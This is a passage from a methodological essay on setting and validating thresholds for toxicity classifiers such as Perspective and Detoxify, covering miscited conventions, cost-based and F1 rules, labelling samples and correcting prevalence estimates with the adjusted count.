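Jigsaw suggested that social scientists experiment with 0.7 or 0.9. Researchers citing its documentation have turned this into several different recommendations. *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (2022) calls 0.7 "the Google recommended threshold setting". *Encouraging Emotion Regulation in Social Media Conversations through Self-Reflection* (2023) cites Perspective as recommending 0.9 for research. It adds that a high value reduces bias, which is Jigsaw's reason for using a high threshold when filtering data.

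*Toxicity Begets Toxicity* (2025), a study of political podcasts, uses a threshold of 0.7 and cites Jigsaw's section on supporting human moderators for it. In ModsysML's copy of that section, 0.7 appears only as the top of the uncertain band. *From toxicity to conformity* (Alvisi, Popa and colleagues, 2026), a study of some 500 million Telegram messages, describes its threshold as one "suggested by Perspective API documentation".

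Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, analysed about 500 million comments from eight platforms and counted those scoring above 0.6 as toxic. They took the threshold from existing literature and justified it by saying that a score of 0.6 means six in ten readers would find a comment toxic. Later in the same passage, they describe 0.6 as "recommended by the Perspective API", but in ModsysML's copy it appears only as an example of a training label.

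The six-in-ten argument is weak even if we take the score at face value, because any threshold above 0.5 would also represent a majority of readers. It also conflicts with Kumar and colleagues' pilot, in which raters still tended to call comments scoring between 0.6 and 0.7 "not toxic". Avalle and colleagues repeated their main analyses at 0.5 and got consistent results, but they reported no check at a higher threshold such as 0.7 or 0.9.

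Avalle and colleagues checked their results with a second classifier, Detoxify, also at 0.6. Two years later, Yue and Vance (2026) retested some of those findings in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, using Detoxify in place of Perspective. They described 0.6 as Detoxify's "usual threshold", although at 0.6 it flagged only half as many comments as crowd-workers called toxic. Using the same number makes sense when retesting an earlier study, but Detoxify has no settled convention. *BEAVER* (2025), which describes a tool for verifying language models, uses 0.5. The maintainers' 0.7 on GitHub was also borrowed. A user had asked whether to follow Perspective's ".70 for social scientists", and a maintainer replied that 0.7 sounded like a good starting point.

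### How Hua and colleagues validated 0.7

The validated guidance that Hartmann and colleagues mention comes from two papers on the 2018 US House elections. Hua, Ristenpart and Naaman (2020) set the threshold in *Towards Measuring Adversarial Twitter Interactions against Candidates in the US Midterm Elections*, for which they collected 1.7 million tweets involving 786 candidates. They were looking for adversarial tweets, defined as messages intended to hurt, embarrass or humiliate a particular person, and they wanted few false alarms.

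They sampled 10 tweets from each tenth of Perspective's scale, and annotators judged 44 of the 100 to be adversarial. A threshold of 0.7 gave a precision of 90%, a recall of 61% and an F1 of 0.73. A program that measures sentiment reached almost the same F1, 0.72, but its precision was only 66%, so they preferred Perspective.

These percentages come from very few tweets. Thirty of the 100 scored above 0.7, and 27 of those were adversarial, so the 95% confidence interval for precision runs from about 74% to 97%. Later checks supported the precision estimate, though. Hua and colleagues drew seven more sets of 100 from the tweets Perspective had flagged, and between 92 and 97 in each set were adversarial, an average of 95%.

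Recall is much less certain, because the sample had the same number of tweets at every level of the scale, while most real tweets score low. Of the 70 sampled tweets below the threshold, 17 (24%) were adversarial. The companion paper, *Characterizing Twitter Users Who Engage in Adversarial Interactions against Political Candidates* (Hua, Naaman and Ristenpart, 2020), reports that 14% of 1.2 million replies to candidates scored above 0.7. At that rate, 140 of every 1,000 replies would be flagged, and at 90% precision, 126 of those would be adversarial. Recall would be 38% if 24% of the other 860 were also adversarial, but 75% if only 5% were. It is not possible to tell from the 100 labelled tweets which figure is closer.

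The high precision also applies only to whether a tweet attacks somebody. Among flagged replies to candidates, 75% attacked the candidate being replied to, and among flagged mentions only 56% attacked the candidate mentioned. Hua and colleagues give the example of Omar Navarro, who was running against Maxine Waters. Of 100 flagged replies to him, 91 were adversarial but only 18 targeted him, because many users attacked Waters instead. Counting flagged replies as abuse of Navarro would have overstated it about fivefold.

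The companion paper also shows how much the flagged rate depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of replies flagged | 28% | 21% | 14% | 9% | 4% |

At every threshold, a relatively small group of users wrote a large share of the flagged replies, so this finding does not depend on using 0.7. Hua and colleagues also had two people code each of 690 tweets. Both coders called more than 75% of the flagged tweets uncivil, and at least one coder did so for nearly all of them. This supports their use of 0.7 to identify highly adversarial users. They explicitly distinguished toxic from adversarial language, since people can swear without attacking anyone, and an attack need not include swearing.

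*Biases in Toxicity Detection Models* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2024) and its companion paper cite each other in support of a threshold of 0.7. Both come from the same team and use the same data, so a researcher who cites both is relying on one validation. *Biases in Toxicity Detection Models* also cites the companion paper for the claim that thresholds are usually between 0.5 and 0.7. Hua and colleagues had tested thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 on their own data but did not survey what other researchers used.

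### Other checks, other numbers

Studies that checked thresholds against different human judgements chose different thresholds. *Twitter Users' Behavioral Response to Toxic Replies* (2022) uses 0.5 on Perspective's separate "severe toxicity" score. Two coders labelled 200 random tweets, and their labels agreed best with Perspective's at around that threshold. The coders agreed with each other on 94% of the tweets, with a kappa of 0.69. If both labelled about the same number of tweets toxic, that number was only about 22, which is very little evidence for preferring 0.5 to 0.4 or 0.6.

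Maximising F1 always produces a threshold, even when the resulting classification is nearly useless. Kumar and colleagues looked for the threshold with the best F1 on their large survey and found that anything from 0.18 to 0.49 did equally well. Precision was 0.35 and accuracy 0.37 across that range, which suggests that the classifier was flagging nearly every comment. They also looked for the best threshold for each participant, and for 21.6% of participants it was 0, which labels everything toxic.

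Sometimes no threshold works. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study by Gervais and colleagues that compared Perspective with human coding of political incivility in tweets from members of Congress. The best F1 at any threshold was 0.33, compared with 0.73 in Hua and colleagues' test on tweets to politicians. Part of that gap may come from the samples, because 44% of Hua and colleagues' sample was adversarial, which makes a high F1 easier to reach. Even so, a good result on tweets to politicians does not guarantee a good result on tweets from them.

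The podcast study, *Toxicity Begets Toxicity*, tested its borrowed threshold of 0.7 with human annotators and other models, and concludes that it is reasonable. GPT-4o, for example, labeled as toxic 86% of the segments that started the study's toxic exchanges, and two other models agreed with Perspective in nearly 93% of cases where it scored above 0.7. But these model comparisons cover only segments above the threshold. They provide some evidence about precision, but don't show how many toxic segments scored below 0.7 or whether 0.6 would have worked as well.

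### What the advice assumes

A threshold that works well in one setting will work in another only if the two are similar in the relative harm of false positives and false negatives, the proportion of texts that are toxic, the version of the classifier, and the human standard for what counts as toxic. Most published advice covers one or two of these conditions.

| Advice | Error to avoid | Prevalence | Human standard |
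|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw, 0.7 or 0.9 for research | Not stated | Not stated | Toxicity, for studying harassment |
| Jigsaw, 0.9 or 0.95 for filtering | Discarding harmless text | Not stated | Toxicity |
| Jigsaw, 0.9 for review | Wasting moderators' time | Not stated | Toxicity, according to nine in ten readers |
| Jigsaw, 0.3 to 0.7 for review | Misjudging close cases | Half toxic, by implication | Toxicity |
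| Coral, 0.8 | Not stated | Not stated | Toxicity |
| Detoxify maintainers, 0.7 | Left to the user | Not stated | Toxicity, by Jigsaw's labels |
| Unitary, 0.9 for "toxic" | Both equally, through F1 | That of its internal data | Its internal labels |
| OpenDCAI, 0.5 | Not stated | Not stated | Toxicity |
| Avalle and colleagues, 0.6 | False positives | Not stated | Toxicity, according to most readers |
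| Hua and colleagues, 0.7 | False positives | 44% in the test sample | Intent to hurt, embarrass or humiliate |

The table does not list classifier versions because none of this advice specifies one. Specifying a version was hardly possible for Perspective because, as Hartmann and colleagues report, Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing a changelog or letting users choose a version.

Prevalence is the most damaging omission. The two recall estimates for the House candidates' replies imply that between 17% and 33% of the replies were adversarial. Suppose a researcher applied the same classifier and threshold of 0.7 to a corpus where only 2% of texts were adversarial, and the true and false positive rates stayed the same. Precision would fall from 90% to between 27% and 47%. Most flagged texts would be false alarms, even though the researcher had followed the best-documented precedent.

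The human standard matters just as much. Jigsaw offered 0.7 for studying harassment, but *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* applies it to misogyny. Scores for explicitly misogynistic tweets peaked above 0.7, but the paper describes toxicity as a poor predictor of misogyny overall, and of implicit hate against women in particular. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the implicit cases but would also flag more of the other tweets with similar scores.

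### The case for a shared convention

There is a reasonable defence of using a conventional number anyway. Hartmann and colleagues, who are critical of Perspective, acknowledge that standardising on one tool made studies easier to compare. A shared threshold can do the same, even if it gives the wrong prevalence in every corpus. For two corpora A and B with the same true and false positive rates, the formula for the flagged rate gives

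flagged rate in A − flagged rate in B = (prevalence in A − prevalence in B) × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

As long as the classifier flags toxic texts more often than harmless ones, the corpus with more toxicity also has the higher flagged rate, but the difference between the flagged rates is smaller than the true difference. For example, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%, forums with 10% and 5% toxic comments have flagged rates of 9.8% and 5.9%.

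This stops working when the error rates differ. If members of the second forum often swear at each other in a friendly way, its false positive rate might be 7%, and its flagged rate would then be 10.7%. The less toxic forum would look more toxic, even with the same threshold for both. The same can happen when a researcher compares two languages, scores from before and after a model update, or Perspective and Detoxify at a threshold of 0.6.

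A convention could also stop researchers from picking whichever threshold gives the most striking result, but only if it were a single number. Currently, a researcher can find a published paper that calls 0.6, 0.7 or 0.9 Perspective's recommended value, and *RealToxicityPrompts* is a well-known precedent for 0.5.

Jigsaw deserves less criticism than the papers that cite it, because it advised social scientists to experiment with thresholds and never told them to use one fixed value. A study that tries only 0.7 and calls it recommended has not followed that advice. But experimenting alone does not show which threshold is right. Jigsaw's two suggested thresholds flag 14% and 4% of the replies in Hua and colleagues' data, and researchers would need human labels from the same corpus to tell whether either figure is close to the true rate.

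## Setting a threshold for decisions about single texts

A site owner who deletes comments, an engineer who filters training text and a researcher who labels posts all have to decide about one text at a time. The published thresholds come from other corpora and other purposes, so each of these users needs their own. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Name the decision and what will happen to a flagged text.
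2. Write down what counts as toxic for that decision.
3. Score the corpus and draw texts from every part of the score range.
4. Have people label them without seeing the scores.
5. Weight the labels so that they represent the whole corpus.
6. Choose a rule for turning the labels into a threshold, and apply it.
7. Check the threshold on labelled texts that played no part in choosing it.

### The decision and the labelling standard

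A site that both warns commenters and deletes comments is making two decisions, and each needs its own threshold.

The wording of the labelling standard affects the labels. Before their 2021 survey, Kumar and colleagues asked people what they look for when deciding whether a comment is "toxic", "hateful" or "offensive", and analysed 225 answers. About 60% of those asked about "toxic" mentioned insults and 19% mentioned profanity. Of those asked about "hateful", 55% mentioned insults and 12% profanity, and more people mentioned attacks on someone's identity. A site that bans harassment but allows swearing should tell its annotators that swearing is allowed, because many of them will otherwise count it as toxic.

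Annotators should also see what a moderator would see, even if the classifier sees less. In *Sadness, Anger, or Anxiety*, Aleksandric, Pankaj and colleagues (2023) had annotators read whole Twitter conversations before labelling each tweet, although the classifiers scored each tweet alone. If annotators see only the isolated tweet, their labels cannot be used to identify the mistakes that the classifier makes for lack of context.

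Some mismatches are too large for a threshold to fix. In *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*, Kumar, Hancock and colleagues (2022) noticed that many high-scoring comments were sexual remarks that members of adult communities had invited. They excluded those communities and their 79 million comments instead of raising the threshold for every community.

### Which texts to label

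A random sample is the simplest choice and needs no weights, but it works well only where toxic texts are fairly common. *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (Saveski, Roy and Roy, 2021) labelled 3,000 random tweets from conversations around news outlets. Its reported results imply that roughly a quarter were toxic, which amounts to hundreds of tweets. A random sample of the same size from a corpus with 1% toxicity would contain about 30 toxic texts.

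The alternative is to sample by score. Suppose a site has 100,000 comments and labels 100 from each of four score bands. The numbers are invented:

| Score | Comments in the corpus | Toxic among 100 labelled | Estimated toxic in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 90,000 | 2 | 1,800 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 6,000 | 15 | 900 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 3,000 | 40 | 1,200 |
| 0.9 and above | 1,000 | 80 | 800 |

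Each labelled comment in the lowest band stands for 900 comments, and each one in the top band stands for 10. With these weights, the corpus contains about 4,700 toxic comments. A threshold of 0.7 flags 4,000 comments, of which 2,000 are toxic, so precision is 50% and recall is 43%. Counting labelled comments without the weights would give a precision of 60% and a recall of 88%.

The recall estimate is imprecise even with the weights. Two toxic comments out of 100 are consistent with a true rate from about 0.2% to 7%, or between about 200 and 6,300 toxic comments in a band of 90,000. Recall at 0.7 could therefore be anywhere from 22% to 64%. A user who cares about recall has to label many more low-scoring texts, while one who cares only about precision can skip them and label texts above the thresholds under consideration.

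In a pilot, Kumar and colleagues found that raters disagreed most about comments scoring between 0.5 and 0.8, so they took half of their final sample from that range and at least 5% from every tenth of the scale. To test how many raters each comment needs, they had ten people rate each of 200 comments. After two ratings, the share of raters calling a comment toxic was within 10% of its final value for 37% of the comments. After five ratings, it was within 10% for 78%, and further ratings added little. Five raters is a sensible number when the standard is what the public finds toxic. Trained moderators who apply a written policy may agree after fewer ratings, but that needs checking.

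### Weighing the cost of each error

The most defensible rule starts from what the errors cost. Let p be the probability that a text is toxic, c_FP the cost of flagging a harmless text (a false positive) and c_FN the cost of missing a toxic one (a false negative). Flagging the text costs (1 − p) × c_FP on average, and leaving it alone costs p × c_FN. Flagging is at least as good when

(1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN

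which rearranges to

p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false flag, so neither error needs an absolute value. If a miss is four times as bad as a false flag, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. Among five texts that each have a 0.2 probability of being toxic, we expect one to be toxic. Flagging all five would then cause four false flags, and flagging none would cause one miss, so the two choices are equally bad.

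The rule applies to the probability that a text is toxic, so a raw score must be converted first. If the score was calibrated on a set in which half the texts are toxic, a probability of 0.2 corresponds to a raw score of about 0.69 when 10% of the corpus is toxic, and about 0.92 when 2% is. A user who correctly derives 0.2 from the rule but enters it as the raw-score threshold will flag far too many texts.

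With labels from the corpus, the conversion is unnecessary. In the example site's four bands, 2%, 15%, 40% and 80% of comments are toxic. Only the top two bands exceed 20%, so the score threshold is 0.7. A site owner who is unsure about the ratio can try others. At two to one, the probability threshold is 0.33 and the score threshold is still 0.7. At eight to one, the probability threshold is 0.11 and the score threshold drops to 0.5.

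The same reasoning gives the two thresholds that Unitary recommends, one for sending content to review and a higher one for blocking it. Suppose that a human review costs r and always reaches the right verdict. Compared with review, publishing has a lower expected cost when p < r / c_FN, and deleting does when p > 1 − r / c_FP. If a false deletion costs 1, a miss costs 4 and a review costs 0.25, the site should publish below a probability of about 0.06, delete above 0.75, and review everything between. In the example, the site would publish comments that score below 0.5, delete those that score 0.9 or higher, and review the 9,000 between.

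The cost rule gives every miss the same cost, even though a missed death threat is much worse than a missed sneer. The toxicity score does not distinguish the two, so a site where threats are a concern should set a separate threshold on a threat score, using texts labeled for threats.

### Precision, capacity, F1 and accuracy

A precision target sets the threshold at the lowest score at which, say, 75% of flagged texts are toxic. It suits a researcher who needs examples of abuse with few false positives, or a site that deletes comments without review. In the example, this threshold is 0.9. Precision there is 80%, but recall, which the rule does not measure, is only 17%.

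Texts just above a threshold are also usually less likely to be toxic than its overall precision suggests. Kumar, Hancock and colleagues found that, for accounts they had classed as abusive, 56% of comments scoring above 0.5 for severe toxicity were toxic, as were 68% of those above 0.7. There were 64 million comments above the lower threshold and 27 million above the higher one. These figures imply that lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5, and so accepting 56% precision, adds 37 million comments, of which only about 47% are toxic.

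A capacity rule sets the threshold by how many texts people can review. If the example site's moderators can read 4,000 comments, they take the 4,000 with the highest scores, which puts the threshold at 0.7. This needs no labels or calibration, because it uses only the order of the scores. The drawback is that when abuse surges, a queue of fixed length catches a smaller share of it, whereas a fixed threshold makes the queue longer. Labels are still useful for estimating how many toxic comments fall below the threshold. If the moderators could read only 1,000 comments, an estimated 1,200 toxic ones scoring between 0.7 and 0.9 would go unread, which would be a good reason to hire more moderators.

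Maximum F1 is popular because it requires no decision about costs. But it implies one anyway. F1 can be written as

F1 = 2 × toxic texts flagged / (all texts flagged + all toxic texts)

Flagging one more text that has probability p of being toxic adds, on average, 2p to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if 2p is greater than the current F1, so the best threshold is where p equals half of the best F1. In the example, the best F1 is 0.46, at a score threshold of 0.7, so the rule flags comments with a probability above 0.23. This treats a miss as a little over three times as bad as a false flag. With a better classifier and a best F1 of 0.9, the rule would treat the two errors as almost equally bad, although there is no reason why the harm of a missed insult should depend on the quality of the classifier.

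The F1 optimum also moves with the proportion of toxic texts in the sample. The table keeps the example classifier's true and false positive rates fixed and changes only the prevalence:

| Toxic share of the sample | F1 at 0.5 | F1 at 0.7 | F1 at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 4.7% | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| 0.5% | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

The best of these thresholds is 0.5 in the balanced sample, 0.7 in the site's own corpus and 0.9 where toxicity is very rare. The threshold has to rise as toxicity gets rarer to keep false flags down. Anyone who chooses the threshold that maximizes F1 on a sample enriched with toxic texts, without reweighting the sample to match the real rate of toxicity, will probably set it too low.

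Choosing the threshold that maximizes accuracy, the share of texts labelled correctly, is the same as applying the cost rule with equal costs for misses and false flags. A text is flagged when it is more likely toxic than not, which can mean flagging hardly anything where toxic texts are rare. On the example site, flagging nothing labels 95.3% of comments correctly. A threshold of 0.7 catches 2,000 toxic comments but wrongly flags 2,000 others, so its accuracy is the same, though few site owners would consider the two policies equally good.

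### Three thresholds from Reddit and Twitter

Studies that labelled their own data have used different criteria and arrived at different thresholds. Kumar, Hancock and colleagues aimed for high precision, and Aleksandric and colleagues aimed for high accuracy. Seckin, Truong and colleagues (2025) maximised F1 in *Identifying Constructive Conflict in Online Discussions through Controversial yet Toxicity Resilient Posts*.

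| Study | Score | Labelled texts | Result at the chosen threshold | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar, Hancock and colleagues | Perspective, severe toxicity | 16,000 Reddit comments | Precision 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Aleksandric and colleagues | Perspective, toxicity | 943 tweets | Accuracy 0.95 | 0.6 |
| Seckin and colleagues | OpenAI moderation, highest category score | 350 Reddit posts and comments | F1 0.68 | 0.5 |

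The studies used different scores as well as different rules, so their order in the table does not rank them from strictest to most lenient.

For the Reddit accounts, the team reused comments from the 2021 survey and tried five Perspective scores at every threshold. Only severe toxicity reached a precision of 0.75, with an F1 of 0.02, which implies that it caught about 1% of the toxic comments. At a threshold of 0.9, the ordinary toxicity score had a precision of 0.51 and an implied recall of about 16%. The team chose to prioritize precision and stated that they would undercount toxic comments.

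They knew that the survey sample contained too few harmless comments, so they labelled fresh ones. They first classed an account as abusive if it had ever posted a comment scoring above 0.9, and then drew 200 comments from abusive accounts and 200 from other accounts at each of several thresholds:

| Severe toxicity threshold | Precision, abusive accounts | Precision, other accounts |
|---|---|---|
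| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | No such comments |

The precision of 0.79 at a threshold of 0.9 confirms the original choice. Precision differs between the columns because toxic comments are more common among people who have posted them before, so an account's history affects precision in the same way as prevalence does in a corpus. The team therefore lowered the threshold to 0.8 for abusive accounts only, which increased the number of comments they could study from 1.7 million to 14 million. A moderator could also use a lower threshold for repeat offenders to send more of their comments to review, but automatically deleting comments on that basis would punish people for their record.

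In the Twitter study, an accuracy of 0.95 was only slightly better than flagging nothing, which would have been right 93.2% of the time because only 64 of the 943 tweets were toxic. Perspective reached that accuracy at a threshold of 0.6, with about 47 errors against 64 for flagging nothing. Thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8 gave an accuracy of 0.94, a difference of perhaps ten tweets. Aleksandric and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and rejected it because its accuracy was at most 0.89. That is worse than flagging nothing, but GPT-3.5 may still have caught more of the 64 toxic tweets than Perspective did. Readers would need recall and precision, not just accuracy, to compare the two.

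Seckin and colleagues used the same 350 labelled texts to compare three classifiers and to choose the threshold. OpenAI's classifier had the highest AUC, 0.91, compared with 0.87 for Perspective. For each text, they used the highest of OpenAI's category scores, leaving out categories such as violence that did not fit their definition of toxicity. An F1 of 0.68 implies a probability threshold of about 0.34 if the labelled texts resemble the corpus. That threshold treats a miss as about twice as bad as a false flag. The paper gives no reason for this ratio, but the choice matters little because the threshold is used only to describe the data, and the main model uses the scores themselves.

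### Checking the threshold on other texts

A threshold chosen as the best of many will look better on the texts used to choose it than on new ones. The sample code in Unitary's guide illustrates this. It demonstrates the search on ten random scores and ten random labels, then prints the "best" threshold with its F1. The code will nearly always report a best threshold, even though the scores carry no information about the labels.

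Saveski and colleagues chose their threshold on 600 of their 3,000 labelled tweets, aiming to balance precision and recall, and tested it on the other 2,400. The threshold was 0.531, and on the test tweets its accuracy was 0.82 and its F1 was 0.63. The threshold's third decimal place is surely noise with 600 tweets, but the performance figures are trustworthy because they come from tweets that weren't used to choose the threshold.

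They also reported results for only the test tweets on which all three raters agreed, where accuracy rose to 0.91 and F1 to 0.73. These results show that many of the apparent errors were on disputed tweets, but they shouldn't replace the lower figures, because a moderator can't skip the comments that people disagree about.

The held-out texts should come from the corpus where the threshold will be used, ideally from a later date than the texts used to choose it. If they were sampled by score, they need the same weighting. A user who changes the threshold after seeing the test results needs a new test set, because the old one has influenced the choice.

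### When no threshold is good enough

The test may show that every threshold performs badly. In *Incivility or Invalidity?* (2025), a study of congressional tweets by Gervais, Dye and Chin, the best F1 was 0.33.

If F1 never exceeds 0.33, the scores are unsuitable for most uses. Any threshold with a precision of 90% has a recall of at most about 20%. Any threshold that catches 90% of the uncivil tweets has a precision of at most about 20%, so at least about four in five flags are wrong. Flagging every tweet would also give an F1 of 0.33 if a fifth of the tweets were uncivil.

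Choosing a cutoff by manually annotating similar texts does not solve this problem. *Political Elites in the Attention Economy* (2024) used manual annotation to set a Detoxify threshold of 0.82 for posts by American legislators, and flagged 0.8% of their tweets as uncivil. The flagged tweets may well be uncivil, but politicians can express contempt in clean language, and a high threshold on a toxicity score will miss much of that contempt.

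Television news presents the same problem. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) compared Perspective scores with human ratings of snippets from news programmes. The scores did not distinguish levels of incivility among snippets that people rated below six, and rose only for the more uncivil ones. Only one civil or borderline snippet from the news shows scored above 0.5, so flags at that threshold were fairly reliable, but some clearly uncivil snippets also scored low. Lowering the threshold to catch them would also flag the many civil snippets with the same scores.

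In the survey by Kumar and colleagues, Perspective gave "holy shit, you are perfect!" a score of 0.83, although all the raters called it not at all toxic. A political insult in capital letters scored 0.48, although the raters found it quite toxic. Any threshold that flags the insult also flags the compliment. Of 100 comments that Perspective had badly overrated, 82 contained profanity that did not bother the raters.

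In these cases a user needs a different tool. One option is to have a language model rate texts against a written standard. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025) did this for posts about immigration, using a scale from 1 to 5. The user then has to decide which ratings count as toxic and test that new threshold on human labels in the same way.

### Whose labels set the threshold

All of these rules treat the human labels as the truth, and the labels depend on who provides them. In the 2021 survey, at least one rater disagreed with the others about 85% of the comments. Kumar and colleagues estimated how a rater's background changed the odds of calling a random comment toxic, with other traits held constant:

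| Rater | Odds of calling a comment toxic |
|---|---|
| Religion very important to them, compared with not important | 1.84 times |
| LGBTQ+ | 1.64 times |
| Has been a target of toxic content | 1.48 times |
| Parent | 1.33 times |
| Has seen others targeted | 0.78 times |

Men and women did not differ significantly.

With a cost ratio of four to one and a corpus with 10% toxicity, the raw threshold was 0.69. If a second panel of annotators has 1.64 times the odds of calling any given comment toxic, the same cost rule gives a raw threshold of about 0.58. This calculation is rough because the real effect may vary by score, but the change is larger than many of the differences researchers argue over when choosing between 0.6 and 0.7.

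Kumar and colleagues fitted a threshold to each participant, based on which comments that person did not want to see online. The median was 0.61. Average accuracy rose from 0.37 with a single threshold for everyone to 0.68 with individual thresholds. Part of that gain is probably luck, because each person had rated only 20 comments and they describe no test on further ones. Separate thresholds for demographic groups helped much less, with the best grouping, by age, raising accuracy to 0.44.

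People within a demographic group disagree almost as much as people in general, so a demographically balanced panel will not remove the disagreement. This gives sites good reason to offer each reader their own filter if they can. A site that deletes comments for everyone has to choose whose judgement counts, and using a majority vote is one way of choosing. If one annotator in five belongs to the group that a comment attacks, the other four can outvote that person every time. The site can instead have members of the group label those comments, or record the share of annotators who object and decide how large a share is enough to delete a comment.

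## Estimating how much of a corpus is toxic

A threshold that works well for moderating comments can give a very wrong estimate of how many are toxic. On the example site, 4.7% of the 100,000 comments are toxic. An owner who considers a miss four times as bad as a false flag sets the threshold at 0.7, which flags 4% of comments. One who considers a miss eight times as bad sets it at 0.5 and flags 10%. One who wants a precision of at least 75% sets it at 0.9 and flags 1%. The flagged rates differ tenfold, though each threshold may suit its owner.

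When a site acts on individual texts, every error does some harm. In a count of toxic texts, misses and false flags cancel out if there are equally many of each, but rules for choosing a threshold based on the harm from errors, precision or F1 are not designed to make them equal.

A researcher could choose the threshold at which false positives equal false negatives in number, as Wulczyn and colleagues did for attacks on Wikipedia. The flagged rate then matches the true rate, but only at one prevalence. Suppose a classifier flags 50% of toxic texts and 1.02% of harmless ones. In a corpus where 2% of texts are toxic, the errors balance and the flagged rate is also 2%. But if the toxic share rose from 1% to 4%, the flagged rate would only double, from 1.5% to 3%.

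### Correcting the flagged rate

The alternative is to accept that the flagged rate is wrong and correct it. Take a corpus of N texts with prevalence π. It contains πN toxic texts, and the classifier flags a share of them equal to the true positive rate (TPR). It also contains (1 − π)N harmless texts, and the classifier flags a share of those equal to the false positive rate (FPR). Adding the two groups of flagged texts and dividing by N gives

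flagged rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

Collecting the terms in π gives flagged rate − FPR = π × (TPR − FPR), so

π = (flagged rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This estimate is called the adjusted count. In medical testing, Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) showed that the share of people who test positive is a biased estimate of the share who have the disease, and gave the adjustment. Forman's *Quantifying counts and costs via classification* (2008) addressed the same bias in counts from automatic classifiers.

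The following invented example applies the correction at two thresholds to a corpus where 2% of texts are toxic:

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| False positive rate | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Toxic texts flagged, as a share of the corpus | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| Harmless texts flagged, as a share of the corpus | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| Flagged rate | 6.7% | 1.5% |
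| Adjusted count | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The flagged rate is more than three times the prevalence at the lower threshold and too low at the higher one, but correcting either rate gives 2%. At the lower threshold, the calculation is (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02.

The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. If the researcher wrongly takes the false positive rate at the lower threshold to be 0.04, the estimate becomes (0.067 − 0.04) / (0.90 − 0.04), or 3.1%, so an error of one percentage point raises the estimate by more than half. A rate of 0.07 would give an estimate of −0.4%, which is impossible. A negative result usually means that the false positive rate is lower in this corpus than in the labelled texts, or that the labelled sample was too small to measure that rate.

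At the higher threshold, the same proportional error in the false positive rate (0.004 instead of 0.005) changes the estimate only from 2.0% to 2.2%. When nearly all texts are harmless, a threshold with few false positives usually gives a more stable estimate, even if it misses half the toxic texts.

Forman proposed several rules for choosing the threshold at which to apply the correction. One selects the threshold with the largest gap between the true and false positive rates, because the correction divides by this gap, so a small gap magnifies every error. Another selects the threshold where the true positive rate is about 0.5. In this example, the first rule selects the lower threshold, where the gap is 0.85 rather than 0.495, and the second selects the higher one, which is the better choice.

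### How uncertain the estimate is

The sampling error in an adjusted count comes from the flagged rate, the true positive rate and the false positive rate. In a large corpus, the flagged rate is nearly exact. Most of the uncertainty comes from the other two rates, because researchers estimate them from a small number of labelled texts.

Suppose they come from 200 toxic and 1,000 harmless texts. The 95% confidence interval for the prevalence is then about 0.4% to 3.6% at the lower threshold and about 1.1% to 2.9% at the higher one. Labelling 1,200 random texts from the corpus and ignoring the classifier would give about 1.2% to 2.8%, slightly narrower than the interval at the higher threshold. The adjusted count is therefore mainly useful when a researcher already has suitable labels from elsewhere, or wants to use one set of labels for many corpora.

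Bootstrapping is a simple way to get an interval that includes all three sources of error. A researcher draws texts at random from the labelled sample, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the old one, and does the same with the unlabelled texts. The researcher then recalculates the error rates, the flagged rate and the adjusted count, and repeats the procedure many times. The spread of the adjusted counts shows the uncertainty. Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025), in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, used 1,000 repetitions and took the middle 90% of the estimates as the interval. They kept the numbers of positive and negative labelled items fixed in each repetition.

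Resampling only the unlabelled texts would treat the error rates as exact and make the interval far too narrow. Platforms sometimes need only one end of the interval. *Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* (2020) defines an upper bound with a 97.5% probability that the true prevalence does not exceed it. This bound is the figure to report when claiming that violations are rare.

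### An audit that used the correction

*AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) used the adjusted count to estimate how often 17 language models expressed authoritarian views. In one part of the audit, the models discussed statements from psychological questionnaires in their own words. Three other language models judged each answer, which counted as authoritarian only if all three agreed that it was.

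Compared with human labels on 200 answers, the panel of judges had a true positive rate of 0.38 and a false positive rate of 0.03. Missing 62% of its targets would make the panel barely usable for moderation. One of the judges alone had a true positive rate of 0.61 but a false positive rate of 0.12. Einwiller and colleagues preferred the panel because it produced few false positives and the correction could make up for the misses.

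But the correction divides by 0.38 − 0.03 = 0.35, so an error of one point in the flagged rate becomes an error of nearly three points in the estimate. The resulting intervals are very wide:

| Model | Corrected rate of authoritarian answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.7% | 7.4% to 35.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 40.0% | 25.7% to 79.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 52.4% | 34.4% to 100% |
| GigaChat 20B | 79.0% | 51.6% to 100% |

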